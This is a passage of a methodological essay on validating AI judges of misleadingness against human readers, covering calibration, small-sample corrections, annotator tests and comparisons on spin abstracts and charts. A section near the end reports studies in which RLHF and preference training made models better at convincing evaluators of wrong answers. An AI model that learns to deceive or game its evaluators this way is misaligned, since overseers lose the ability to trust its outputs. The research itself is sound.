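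The errors in the table make both curves look more accurate than they are, because they were measured on the same six advertisements used to fit the curves. A separate test is needed to measure how well a curve works on new messages. The isotonic curve is more flexible than the straight line, so it is more likely to fit noise. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic curves overfitted when the judge's scores clustered on a few values, as ratings tend to. With a few dozen messages, the straight line is usually the safer choice.

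Larger samples make isotonic regression more practical. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 300 expert-panel scores of AI diagnoses to calibrate three AI judges, fitting a separate curve for each judge and each type of score. Before calibration, the judges were stricter than the experts and exaggerated the differences between the systems they graded. Calibration reduced the gap between the best and worst systems from 29% to 13%.

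Neither the straight line nor the isotonic curve can correct the order of two phrases that the judge has ranked wrongly. "Halves" misled readers more than "a miracle of modern medicine", but the judge rated the boast higher, perhaps because it sounds worse, while readers discounted it. The straight line keeps the judge's order, and the isotonic curve gives both phrases the same score.

In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) confirmed this on five datasets of human ratings of AI-written text. They tried 17 ways of fitting the scores of four AI judges, and 14 of them produced a statistically significant improvement. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after fitting. Methods that preserve the order of the scores can't change this correlation, but the median also stayed the same for the methods that could have changed it.

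Subasic and colleagues prefer *quantile matching*, which gives the message with the highest rating the highest reader score, the second-highest rating the second-highest score, and so on. In the table, it would assign 0.35 to the "miracle" advertisement and 0.25 to "halves". The fitted scores have the same spread as the readers' scores, whereas the straight line and the isotonic curve pull the scores of extreme messages towards the average. But the spread would match just as well if the judge had rated the advertisements at random. A researcher who wants to know the average effect of messages with a certain rating needs the straight line or the isotonic curve.

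To correct the order, the researcher has to add information. One way is to include features of the message in the equation:

fitted score = *a* + *b* × rating + *c* × (1 if the message gives a relative change without the baseline, otherwise 0)

Suppose that in a larger set of advertisements, *a* and *b* are the same as before and *c* is 0.12. The fitted score for "halves" rises from 0.24 to 0.36, which puts it above the "miracle" advertisement, still at 0.30. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) makes a similar adjustment for the length of AI responses, because AI judges often give long answers higher scores regardless of quality. It combines the judge's score with the length, then fits an isotonic curve to the result, and this ranked the responses more accurately. But each feature needs enough examples to estimate its effect. Only one of the six advertisements in the table leaves out a baseline,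 so a *c* fitted to the table would just reproduce the error for that advertisement.

A fit applies only to the model, prompt, comparison group and audience that produced it. Bickley points out that companies can change or retire a proprietary model without notice, and a new version may use the rating scale differently. If a judge's ratings vary from run to run, the average of five is steadier than a single rating and usually gives a steeper fitted line, so the researcher should use the same number of runs for fitting as for scoring new messages.

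### Correcting an average with a small reader sample

Sometimes the researcher wants to know how misleading a large collection is on average, such as 10,000 health advertisements on a website. The judge can score all of them, but its average will be wrong if it tends to score too high or too low. *Prediction-powered inference* corrects the average with a small random sample of messages that the researcher also tests on readers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which in the terms used here is

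corrected average = judge's average over all messages − average of (judge − readers) over the tested messages

Suppose the judge's fitted scores average 0.20 over all 10,000 advertisements, and the researcher tests 100 of the advertisements on readers. For those 100, the judge's average is 0.22 and the readers' is 0.17. The judge scores them 0.05 too high, so the corrected average for all 10,000 is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. On average, this correction removes the judge's bias however inaccurate the judge is, provided the tested advertisements are a random sample of the collection. If the researcher picked the 100 most suspicious advertisements, the judge's error on them might not be typical.

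A better judge makes the corrected average more precise. With *N* messages in total and *m* of them tested, the standard error is

√(var(judge)/*N* + var(judge − readers)/*m*)

If the reader scores in the example have a standard deviation of 0.13, the average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.013. If the judge's fitted scores correlate with the reader scores at 0.7, the corrected average has a standard error of about 0.009. Getting a standard error that small without the judge would require testing nearly 200 advertisements on readers.

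Doubling the spread of those fitted scores would erase the gain. The variance of (judge − readers) would then be as large as the variance of the reader scores, and the standard error would return to 0.013. Bickley describes roughly this fault in GPT-4's predictions. Fitting an isotonic curve before making the correction, as *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* does, avoids the problem.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes another solution, called PPI++, which multiplies the judge's scores by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. The weight is close to 0 when the judge adds nothing and close to 1 when it is accurate. In the example with doubled scores, the best weight is about one half, which restores the gain. With large samples, the weighted estimate is never less precise than one from readers alone, but it can be worse with very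 few tested messages. The paper's software requires at least 15.

This correction adjusts only the collection's average score. A single message, such as "Halves the risk of stroke", keeps the score the fitted judge gave it, even if that score is far too low.

For a single message, a researcher can combine real and simulated readers in one experiment. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when several such methods make the measured effect more precise, and provide software for dividing a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions. Zhu and colleagues tried this on their foreign-policy experiments by adding simulated answers to human samples that overrepresented certain groups, which sometimes improved the estimated effect.

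## Testing whether an AI judge can stand in for readers

Suppose a fitted judge scores 30 new advertisements, and its scores correlate at 0.70 with the readers' average scores. The judge may be good enough to replace the readers, but a researcher needs other tests to find out. Averages are easier to predict than individual readers' scores, and the correlation could be high just because the set happens to contain a few blatantly misleading advertisements among many harmless ones.

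### Why comparing with an average flatters the judge

Averaging people's ratings removes much of their noise, so an AI judge compared with an average has an easier target than people compared with one another. For *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) collected three human ratings for each of 198 chatbot answers. AI judges' scores correlated with the average of the three at 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was, while pairs of people correlated at only about 0.31 and 0.15. The researchers say averaging probably explains why the judges seemed to agree with people better than people agreed with each other.

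This advantage can be estimated from *r*, the correlation between two people's ratings. The average of *k* people has a reliability of *R* = *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), and one more equally noisy person should correlate with that average at √(*r* × *R*). A fourth person should therefore correlate with the average of three at about 0.42 for technicality and 0.22 for helpfulness. Averaging accounts for less than half of the judges' lead. Some of the rest may come from selection, because for each quality the researchers reported the model that correlated best with these same ratings.

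A fair comparison tests the AI judge and a person against the same target. The researcher sets one person aside, averages everyone else's ratings, and correlates both the judge's scores and that person's ratings with those averages. Repeating this for each person and averaging the correlations gives one figure for the judge and one for people.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, came close to this with SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that three experts had rated. One expert correlated with the average of the other two at 0.76, while the largest AI judge correlated at only 0.55 with the average of all three, a slightly easier target. However, the comparison is only fair if the person set aside answered independently, and these experts had seen one another's first ratings before giving their final ones, which probably made them agree more.

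### Small or easy test sets

With 30 messages, a measured correlation of 0.70 could come from a mediocre judge or an excellent one. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to convert the correlation to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* messages, calculate the interval for *z*, and convert its ends back to correlations.

| Messages | 95% interval around 0.70 |
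|---|---|
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.64 to 0.75 |

These intervals assume independent messages. Thirty messages that consist of ten versions each of three advertisements provide less information than the first row suggests.

Choosing a prompt on the same messages used to test it adds to the problem. If ten prompts all had a true correlation of 0.70 and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 0.82 on 30 messages. Prompts for one model usually make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but the final test should still include only messages that weren't used to choose the prompt.

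An easy set of messages can produce a high correlation, however many it contains. Suppose half the advertisements are harmless, with true scores around 0, and half are blatantly misleading, with true scores around 0.40, and the standard deviation within each half is 0.05. The scores of a judge that can only tell the halves apart would correlate with the true scores at 0.97, but the judge would be useless to an editor choosing between two wordings of the same advertisement.

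In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), three AI judges and two people scored whether pairs of entries matched. The judges' correlations with people were 0.86 to 0.92 overall, but only 0.23 to 0.41 among the 50 or so matching pairs. People gave all the matching pairs high scores, which left little variation to predict, so the lower correlations don't prove that the judges were bad at predicting it. But the high overall correlations are little evidence that the judges can make fine distinctions. A test set for misleadingness should therefore include many moderately misleading messages, and the researcher should report how well the judge ranks versions of the same message.

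Correlation also misses differences in how judges and readers use the scale. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) shows AI judges grading translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect) and giving mostly high marks, unlike the human graders. Fitting is meant to correct this, which can be checked by measuring the gap between fitted and reader scores on new messages. Part of that gap is sampling error in the reader scores. In the earlier example, with 100 readers per group, sampling error has a variance of 0.0018. If the average squared gap is 0.0060, the remaining 0.0042 is the judge's error, so the judge is typically wrong by about 0.065, compared with 0.10 for giving every message the average score.

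### Errors that the judge shares with people

Comparing an AI judge with human annotators can't reveal errors that they share, as Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AltRA-Test*. If people also mistakenly rate "a miracle of modern medicine" above "halves the risk of stroke", they will agree with the judge that made this mistake, and both will be wrong.

Measuring beliefs avoids this particular error, but a judge that accurately forecasts the answers to a leading question will still reproduce the experiment's mistake.

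Agreement also depends on which people supply the ratings. SummEval includes ratings by five crowdworkers as well as the experts, and the AI judge that correlated with the experts at 0.55 correlated with the crowdworkers at only 0.04. Making the judge 64 times larger raised its correlation with the experts but not with the crowdworkers. Narayanan argues that the crowdworkers were measuring something the experts were not, partly because each crowdworker's ratings correlated with those of the other crowdworkers at about 0.62.

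That argument is weaker than it looks, because the judge may have had little to predict. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) reports that the five crowd ratings are identical copies in 807 of the 1,600 records. Agreement among the crowdworkers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was about 0.50. Copies in half of the records would produce roughly that figure even if agreement in the other half were no better than chance. A researcher who relied on the high reliability of the crowd's average rating (0.82 to 0.83 for five ratings) would have missed this problem.

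A second AI judge is not an independent check either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Agreement among three AI judges may therefore be little better as evidence than the judgement of one.

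### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a formal test for deciding whether an AI can replace human annotators. The researcher sets aside one annotator at a time and tests whether the AI agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does, with a margin in the AI's favour because it is cheaper. The AI passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the annotators.

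This requires the same people to label every item, which is rare online. Omar and colleagues remove that requirement by resampling labels, as follows.

1. Draw messages at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set. Draw three people's labels for each.
2. Make a copy of this sample in which the AI's label replaces one of the three, chosen at random.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the original and for the copy.
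4. Add a margin to the copy's alpha, equal to 10% of the disagreement among people. If their alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04.
5. Repeat this 300 times. The AI passes if the copy's figure, with the margin, is higher in at least 95% of the repetitions.

Across 18 models and 20 datasets, a model passed in 71 of the 201 combinations tested. Letting each model use its best prompt raised this to 95, though some of the extra passes may be luck. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on one set of restaurant-style reviews. With the standard prompt, none passed on a set of judgements about persuasion, which is probably the closest of the 20 to misleadingness. Replacing one person in three with a model on that set cut alpha from 0.31 to between 0.01 and 0.18.

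One dataset consisted of images with known correct answers, so the researchers could use it to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. About 100 items were often enough for a decision.

Passing the test means little when people barely agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. A model can also pass overall but fail with some groups of readers. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against all annotators' combined labels, but only one passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

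The test suits direct ratings and expert labels, where each person judges each message. A belief experiment doesn't give a misleadingness score for any single reader, so a group of readers has to take the annotator's place.

### How many people a judge is worth

The number of people whose combined answers the judge can match is more informative than a pass. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, measured this for grammar. They used pairs of sentences in which one was meant to be acceptable and the other not. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and 12 had judged each of 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. The task was to find the pairs whose labels were doubtful because at most half of the people had chosen the intended sentence.

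The researchers put the people in random order 1,000 times. Each time, the first one, three or five people formed a panel, and the researchers scored both the panel and the AI against the remaining people's answers. They used the *F1 score*, which is high only if the panel or the AI catches most of the doubtful pairs without many false alarms.

| | English | Quebec French |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.24 | 0.30 |
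| Three people | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Five people | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Best AI method | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The best AI method matched one person in each language but did not match three people. However, only 19 of the English pairs were doubtful, so the interval for the difference between the AI and three people is wide, from −0.30 to +0.15. This can't rule out the AI being as good as three people, or better. Even a set of 348 items can contain too few of the cases that matter.

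Simple agreement would have given the opposite impression, because when the AI systems chose the better sentence in each English pair, they agreed with the majority of the remaining people 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five did. They nearly always chose the intended answer, which was usually right, but they caught only 9% to 20% of the doubtful pairs, compared with 47% for one person.

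The AI's mistakes also tended to fall on pairs that were hard for other language models. Tang and Qu gave the same pairs to ten other models. Among pairs whose label people supported, those that the main AI filter flagged were 19 percentage points harder for the models than those it accepted. In a repeat in Dutch, planned in advance, the gap was 13 points. Deleting the flagged pairs therefore raised the models' scores, because it removed many pairs that people found clear and models got wrong. An AI judge that screens the messages for a test of other AI systems could make the test easier in the same way.

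The same idea works for misleadingness scores. In the earlier example, an experiment with *n* readers per group has a reliability of *n*/(*n* + 18). Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.70 with scores from 100 readers per group. Dividing by the noise ceiling of 0.92 gives an estimated correlation of 0.76 with the true scores. An experiment has the same correlation with the true scores when √(*n*/(*n* + 18)) = 0.76, which gives *n* ≈ 25. The judge therefore ranks the advertisements about as well as a new experiment with 25 readers per group. If the 0.70 comes from 100 advertisements, the uncertainty in the table above gives a range of about 12 to 50 readers per group.

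The judge's equivalence to readers is limited because running it again mostly repeats its mistakes, whereas recruiting more readers reduces sampling error.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

People who label messages often have to choose one answer even when they would accept several. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They compare forced choice with *response sets*, in which people select every rating they consider reasonable.

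An invented example shows why the difference matters. A hundred people label each of two advertisements "misleading" or "not misleading". Those who find both labels reasonable choose "not misleading" when forced to pick one.

| | Advertisement A | Advertisement B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "misleading" is reasonable | 20 | 20 |
| Only "not misleading" is reasonable | 20 | 80 |
| Both are reasonable | 60 | 0 |
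| Choose "misleading" when forced | 20 | 20 |
| Accept "misleading" | 80 | 20 |

Suppose an AI judge calls both advertisements misleading. Only 20 people agree with it on each one in the forced choices, so the two verdicts look equally wrong. The response sets show that 80 people would accept its verdict on A and only 20 its verdict on B. If the judge resolves doubtful cases in the opposite direction from people, it will score very badly on a forced-choice test because of a difference that most people consider harmless. A researcher who compares judges this way could pick the wrong one.

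For direct ratings, it is worth collecting response sets for at least some messages and scoring the judge by the share of people who accept its answer. The method is less useful for beliefs, because the misleadingness score depends on which interpretation a reader actually adopts.

### Predicting disagreement

A judge can predict every average correctly and still miss that a message divides its readers. For example, the truncated chart described earlier left four-fifths of readers with a credence of 0.20 in the false proposition and the rest with 0.95. A judge that predicts 0.35 for everyone gets the average right but is wrong about every reader.

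Scoring the whole predicted distribution exposes this. At each point on the belief scale, the researcher compares the predicted share of readers at or below that point with one reader's answer, coded as 1 if it is at or below the point and 0 if it is above. The *ranked probability score* for that reader is the average of the squared differences across the scale, and lower is better. For the chart, predicting 0.35 for everyone scores 0.24 on average, while predicting the correct split scores 0.12. This is the best possible average, because even a perfect judge can't predict which group a given reader belongs to.

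Tests on ordinary ratings suggest that AI judges predict disagreement among people badly unless corrected. On 14 benchmarks, Lyu and colleagues compared the probabilities that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave each possible rating with the distribution of people's ratings. The average distance between the two was 0.57, where 0 means the distributions are identical and about 0.83 means they don't overlap. Three other small models did about as badly.

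Human data reduced the error considerably. Adjusting the probabilities for over- or underconfidence lowered the distance to 0.48, and a more flexible conversion lowered it to 0.38. Lyu and colleagues' own method, which learns to alter the model's internal calculations, reached 0.35. In *Post-hoc alignment of LLM-judges to human judgment distribution*, Steindl and colleagues (2026) divide items into three groups by how uncertain the judge is and fit a separate correction for each. Lyu and colleagues' version of this method reached 0.45, or 0.40 with a different input. The original may perform better, since they had to rebuild it from the paper's description and it starts from percentages that the model states in words.

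Most of these benchmarks have only three to five ratings per item, so even a perfect prediction would be some distance from the recorded ratings. The best evidence comes from a set of sentence pairs with 100 ratings each, where the researchers' method reduced the distance from 0.37 to 0.20.

One simpler check that Plank lists is whether people actually disagree about the items that a model expects to divide them. For misleadingness, the researcher can correlate, across messages, the predicted spread of readers' beliefs with the measured spread. A judge that fails this check may still be good enough for average scores, but nobody should use it to look for messages that badly mislead a minority of readers.

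### New topics, techniques and readers

Researchers often test a judge by setting aside a random fifth of the messages. If "halves the risk of stroke" is in the fitting set and "halves the risk of heart attack" is in the test set, this mostly measures how well the judge performs on messages very similar to those it was fitted on, whereas in use it will be given unfamiliar ones.

To test for this, the researcher can set aside every message about one topic, fit the judge to the rest, and measure its error on the missing topic, repeating this for each topic. The researcher can do the same for each technique of misleading. For example, if the fitting set had contained no advertisements that leave out the baseline, the researcher couldn't have estimated the earlier correction for them, and "halves the risk of stroke" would have scored 0.24 when readers put it at 0.35. With a random split, the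 researcher would miss this error as long as a few similar advertisements remained in the fitting set.

The number of topics or techniques limits what such a test can show. A hundred messages that use five techniques give only five trials of how accurate the judge is on a new technique, so the average error over the five is very uncertain.

In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings matched people's significantly less closely on the new versions than on the originals, though the size of the drop varied between models. One possible reason is that the originals were in the models' training data. Test messages should therefore be new, or at least unpublished when the model's training ended.

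An AI judge that has been tested against one group of readers needs a new test before it stands in for a different group. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 20 datasets and found that agreement varied with the property being judged, the people's expertise, and whether a human or a model had written the text. The stroke advertisement scored 0.20 among readers who were comfortable with percentages and 0.50 among those who were not. A judge fitted only to the first group would be wrong by about 0.30 for the second, and testing it on more readers like the first group would not reveal the error.

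### When writers optimise against the judge

All these tests assume that nobody is trying to get a good score. Once a platform rejects advertisements above a certain score, copywriters will revise theirs until they pass. The revised advertisements may mislead fewer readers, or they may mislead them in ways that the judge overlooks.

A copywriter can easily exploit the correction for a missing baseline by putting "from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000" in a footnote that hardly anyone reads. The advertisement then includes the baseline, so its fitted score drops from 0.36 to 0.24, but it misleads readers as much as before. The judge was accurate on the advertisements used to fit it because few of them had footnotes designed to lower the score.

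Choosing the lowest-scoring of several ordinary drafts is less risky than repeatedly revising a draft to lower its score. If the drafts resemble the messages used for fitting, a fitted score of 0.10 still corresponds to an average effect of about 0.10, even for the draft that scored lowest. Calibration fails when repeated revision produces messages unlike those used for fitting.

Training an AI system to score well can have the same effect without anyone intending it. The best-known early demonstration is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to give answers that score highly with human evaluators or with a model of their preferences. Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check answers that a model produced before and after this training. The training made the model better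 at convincing people that it was right, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the same problem in preference training, the stage that makes a model more likely to produce the kind of answer raters prefer. AI raters judged a model's answers to school mathematics problems with and without its explanations. Of the wrong answers they had accepted without an explanation, the raters rejected 72% when shown an explanation the model wrote before preference training, and 60% when shown one it wrote afterwards. The training seems to have made the model's mistakes harder to spot.

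These raters were language models. On 40 problems, their ratings agreed only moderately with those of 19 students (a kappa of 0.50) when both saw the explanations. The study is therefore good evidence that training can make errors more convincing to an AI judge, but weaker evidence that it can make them more convincing to people. The same caution applies to the seller trained against a simulated buyer.

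A system trained against an AI judge needs a final test on human readers whose answers played no part in the training. The researcher should draw the test messages from the system's output after training and compare the readers' scores with the judge's. If the judge's average score for misleadingness is 0.05 and the readers' is 0.20, the system has learned to write messages that the judge scores as less misleading than they are. Adding those messages to the fitting set will correct the judge's scores for the kinds of misleading message found so far, but the system may learn to produce other kinds in further training, so the test has to be repeated with new readers after each round.

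### When to collect new reader data

A judge in regular use needs occasional checks even if nobody is trying to game it, because readers change. If people learn from news coverage to be suspicious of "halves the risk", the phrase will mislead fewer of them, but a judge fitted to older data will keep giving it a high score.

Researchers can check the judge for drift by testing 50 messages, chosen at random from those it recently scored, with 25 readers in each message group and each comparison group. For the judge that is typically wrong by 0.065, the average gap between its scores and the readers' would have a standard error of √(0.0042 + 0.0072)/√50, or about 0.015, so a drift of 0.05 would be easy to detect. If the gap is similar for all messages, changing the constant in the fitted equation is enough. If it comes mainly from one topic or technique, the researchers need more reader data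 on that one.

Researchers need to test the judge against human readers before relying on it for a new audience, a technique that was missing from the fitting set, or a new version of the underlying model. For a new model version, they can first rerun the judge on messages that already have reader scores, which costs little, and recruit new readers only if the fit has worsened or the old scores may have been in the model's training data.

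Whether a single message needs an experiment depends on how close the judge's score is to the threshold for acting. If an editor rejects anything above 0.30, an advertisement that the judge scores at 0.02 can usually run without an experiment. At 0.28, the judge's typical error is large enough that the true score could be above 0.30, and an experiment with 100 readers per group would be more accurate. If a mistake could lead patients to take the wrong drug, the editor should test the advertisement on readers even when its score is low.

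## How AI judgements have compared with human readers

An AI judge of misleadingness should predict how a message affects readers' beliefs. The comparison closest to this ideal uses summaries of cancer research. A randomised trial measured what doctors believed after reading the summaries, and other researchers later asked language models the same questions. The other comparisons use people's answers about charts, their ratings of credibility, or labels from experts and annotators.

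### Cancer research with and without spin

Medical researchers call reporting *spin* when it makes a treatment look more beneficial than its results show. Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of spin on 300 clinicians in the SPIIN trial, published as *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*. They took the abstracts of 30 cancer trials that had found no statistically significant benefit on their main outcome but presented the treatment favourably. They rewrote each abstract without the spin, kept it within 25 words of the original length, and replaced drug names with labels such as "treatment A". Each clinician read one abstract and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

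Clinicians' average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 1.35, so spin probably affects clinicians, but the effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate.

Dividing 0.71 by 10 gives a misleadingness score of about 0.07 relative to a corrected version. This assumes that the warranted belief is 0, which is debatable because a trial without a significant result hasn't shown that the treatment is useless. In one breast cancer trial, the disease took a median of 5.4 months to progress with treatment A and 3.4 months with its comparator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" and the rewritten one that it was "not more effective", but the data established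 neither. Part of the 0.71 may therefore come from corrections that went too far.

On average, spin in the abstracts made clinicians think better of the treatment, even though it also led them to rate the trials as less rigorous (4.5 compared with 5.1). An AI judge fitted to their opinion of the research would have missed the effect on their beliefs about the treatment.

In *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), Yun, Zhang and colleagues gave 22 language models the same 30 pairs of abstracts and the same questions. Spin raised the models' ratings of benefit by 3.38 points on average, nearly five times the effect on clinicians, and the estimated effect was larger for every model than for the clinicians. The models ranged from small medical ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all are now several generations old.

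Many of these models could recognise spin when asked to look for it. Half the abstracts contained spin, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models averaged 67%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But even the models that were right more than 80% of the time were more swayed by spin than the clinicians were. A researcher therefore can't infer a model's answer to a question about a text's subject from its judgement of whether the text is misleading, or the reverse.

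When a single prompt asked models to check for spin and then rate the benefit, the average effect of spin on their ratings fell from 3.38 to 1.14. Telling them whether the abstract contained spin reduced it to 1.94, and giving them their own earlier verdicts reduced it to 2.59. GPT-4o Mini, for example, rated a cervical screening method 7 after the abstract with spin and 3 after the one without, but 4 and 2 with the combined prompt.

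The combined prompt's average of 1.14 is close to the clinicians' 0.71, but this doesn't show that the prompt makes a model simulate a clinician. The prompt was meant to make models resist spin, and a model that resisted spin completely would score zero, which is lower than the clinicians' average. Similar averages also don't show that the model responds to the same abstracts as people do.

The SPIIN trial can't support a comparison of rankings either, only of averages. It had 150 clinicians in each group and 30 abstracts, so only about five people read each version. The confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the estimated effect of spin in a single abstract has a standard error of 2.8 × √(2/5), or about 1.8 points, which is more than twice the average effect.

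The comparison also depends on the audience. Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin”* reports later trials in which patients and caregivers read health news stories with or without spin. Spin raised their ratings of the treatment's benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points. These figures aren't directly comparable with the models' 3.38, because news stories differ from abstracts, but they suggest that the models overstated the effect on patients by much less than the effect on clinicians, who rarely expected much from the treatment whichever version they read.

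Yun and colleagues ran two more tests, for which they had no human data. In the first, they had GPT-4o remove the spin from 150 abstracts in other fields of medicine, and found that spin had an average effect on the models of 1.99 points. The smaller figure may reflect how GPT-4o edits rather than how these fields use spin. In the second, they had the models write plain-language summaries of the cancer abstracts. Three AI evaluators rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial when the summary came from an abstract with spin. This is good evidence that the summaries preserved the favourable slant, but it doesn't show how much they would mislead a patient, because the evaluators were very sensitive to spin.

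Choi and colleagues gave their models particular readers to imitate, which the models above did not have. They supplied profiles of survey respondents and asked how each would react to misinformation. The simulated answers correlated moderately with the respondents' real ones. However, the profiles explained far more of the variation in the simulated answers than in the real ones, often about ten times as much. The models apparently give too much weight to details such as a respondent's age or distrust of doctors. The survey recorded beliefs at only one time, so it can't test whether a model predicts changes in belief.

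### Charts that mislead people and models differently

Tonglet and colleagues showed 19 models released in 2023 and 2024 the four pairs of distorted and plain charts from Lauer and O'Brien's experiment, and asked for the same ratings. The average difference between the ratings of the distorted and plain charts was similar for models and people, although the models gave slightly higher ratings overall. The models' difference was statistically significant for the two pairs with truncated axes, but not for the bubble charts or the three-dimensional pie chart.

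Four pairs are enough to show that models can be misled by a truncated axis, but a correlation calculated from four points is too imprecise to show that models and people are misled by the same charts.

Tonglet and colleagues' larger experiment used questions with correct answers, and the models did much worse on these than people did. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the two collections that have human results.

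| Collection | People, ordinary charts | People, misleading charts | Models, ordinary charts | Models, misleading charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALVI | 80 | 39 | 52 | 24 |
| CHARTOM | 89 | 49 | 48 | 22 |

Misleading charts lowered people's accuracy by about 40 points and the models' by 26 to 28. The models' accuracy had less room to fall, so their smaller drop doesn't show that they were harder to mislead. Across all the misleading charts, they averaged 26%, about what random guessing would achieve. If a model can't read a chart at all, its wrong answer isn't evidence that the distortion misled it, and removing the distortion wouldn't help it answer correctly.

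Whether people or models did better depended on the technique. People correctly answered 92% of questions about charts that misused area, while the models averaged 7%. On charts with two vertical axes, people scored 16% and the models 36%. Using these models' mistakes to predict readers' mistakes would therefore have overstated the risk from misused area, one of the least misleading designs for people, and understated the risk from two vertical axes, one of the most misleading.

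Tonglet and colleagues also raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15 to 20 points for the three models they tried. They had one model extract the chart's numbers into a table and a second model answer from the table alone. This method would help a judge establish the warranted belief, but it would make a simulated reader less like a human one, because the table leaves out the distortion that fools people.

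### Ratings of credibility

Credibility ratings measure misleadingness more closely than many labels do, because a reader who finds a false article credible has probably formed a false belief. But the ratings don't show what readers believed beforehand or which conclusion they drew, and a high rating for a true article doesn't show that it misled anyone.

*Beyond Surface Judgments* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, April 2026) compared eight leading AI judges with human readers of 290 articles of AI-generated disinformation, using 2,043 pairs of human ratings covering credibility and willingness to share. The judges were typically harsher than readers and only weakly reproduced their ranking of the articles. They gave more weight to logical rigour and penalised emotional intensity more heavily than readers did. The judges also agreed far more with one another than with readers, and Xu and colleagues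 conclude that agreement among judges isn't evidence that they can stand in for people.

That conclusion is right, but noise in the human ratings would produce some of the pattern by itself, because each article had only about seven. If two readers' ratings correlated at 0.2, the average of seven ratings would have a reliability of 0.64. Two AI judges that tracked readers' true average perfectly, apart from a little run-to-run variation, might correlate with each other at 0.95, but each would correlate with the measured averages at only √(0.95 × 0.64), or about 0.78. Noise doesn't explain why the judges were harsher or why they relied on different features of the text.

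*From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) provides similar evidence from less noisy data. Two human annotators and two panels of AI judges decided whether groups of texts expressed a disinformation narrative. The AI panels agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.83, but with the annotators at only 0.53 to 0.64. The comparison with the annotators included only cases on which both of them agreed, so their individual mistakes can't account for much of the gap. The AI panels tended to find disinformation where the annotators didn't, most clearly in one of the datasets. However, the two annotators may share an unusual view, and their labels don't show whether the texts misled them.

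AI judges can also respond to who published a message rather than to its content. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models classify 2,286 news outlets as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the results with ratings by NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites against fixed criteria. The models identified 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets, but GPT-4o mini also flagged 32% of the reliable outlets as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 35%. All six models were more likely to flag a reliable outlet if it leaned to the right.

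Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 on the F1 measure when it had only the outlet's web address, compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. Most of the models' success could therefore have come from what they already associated with the outlet. This is a reasonable way to rate an outlet, but a judge of misleadingness that worked this way would give two headlines from the same newspaper similar scores regardless of their content. Loru and colleagues also had people and models carry out the same assessment step by step, and the two groups prioritised different criteria.

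The false alarms would matter more outside the test. If 5 outlets in 100 were unreliable, a judge that caught 90% of them and flagged 32% of the others would flag about 35 outlets, of which only four or five would be unreliable.

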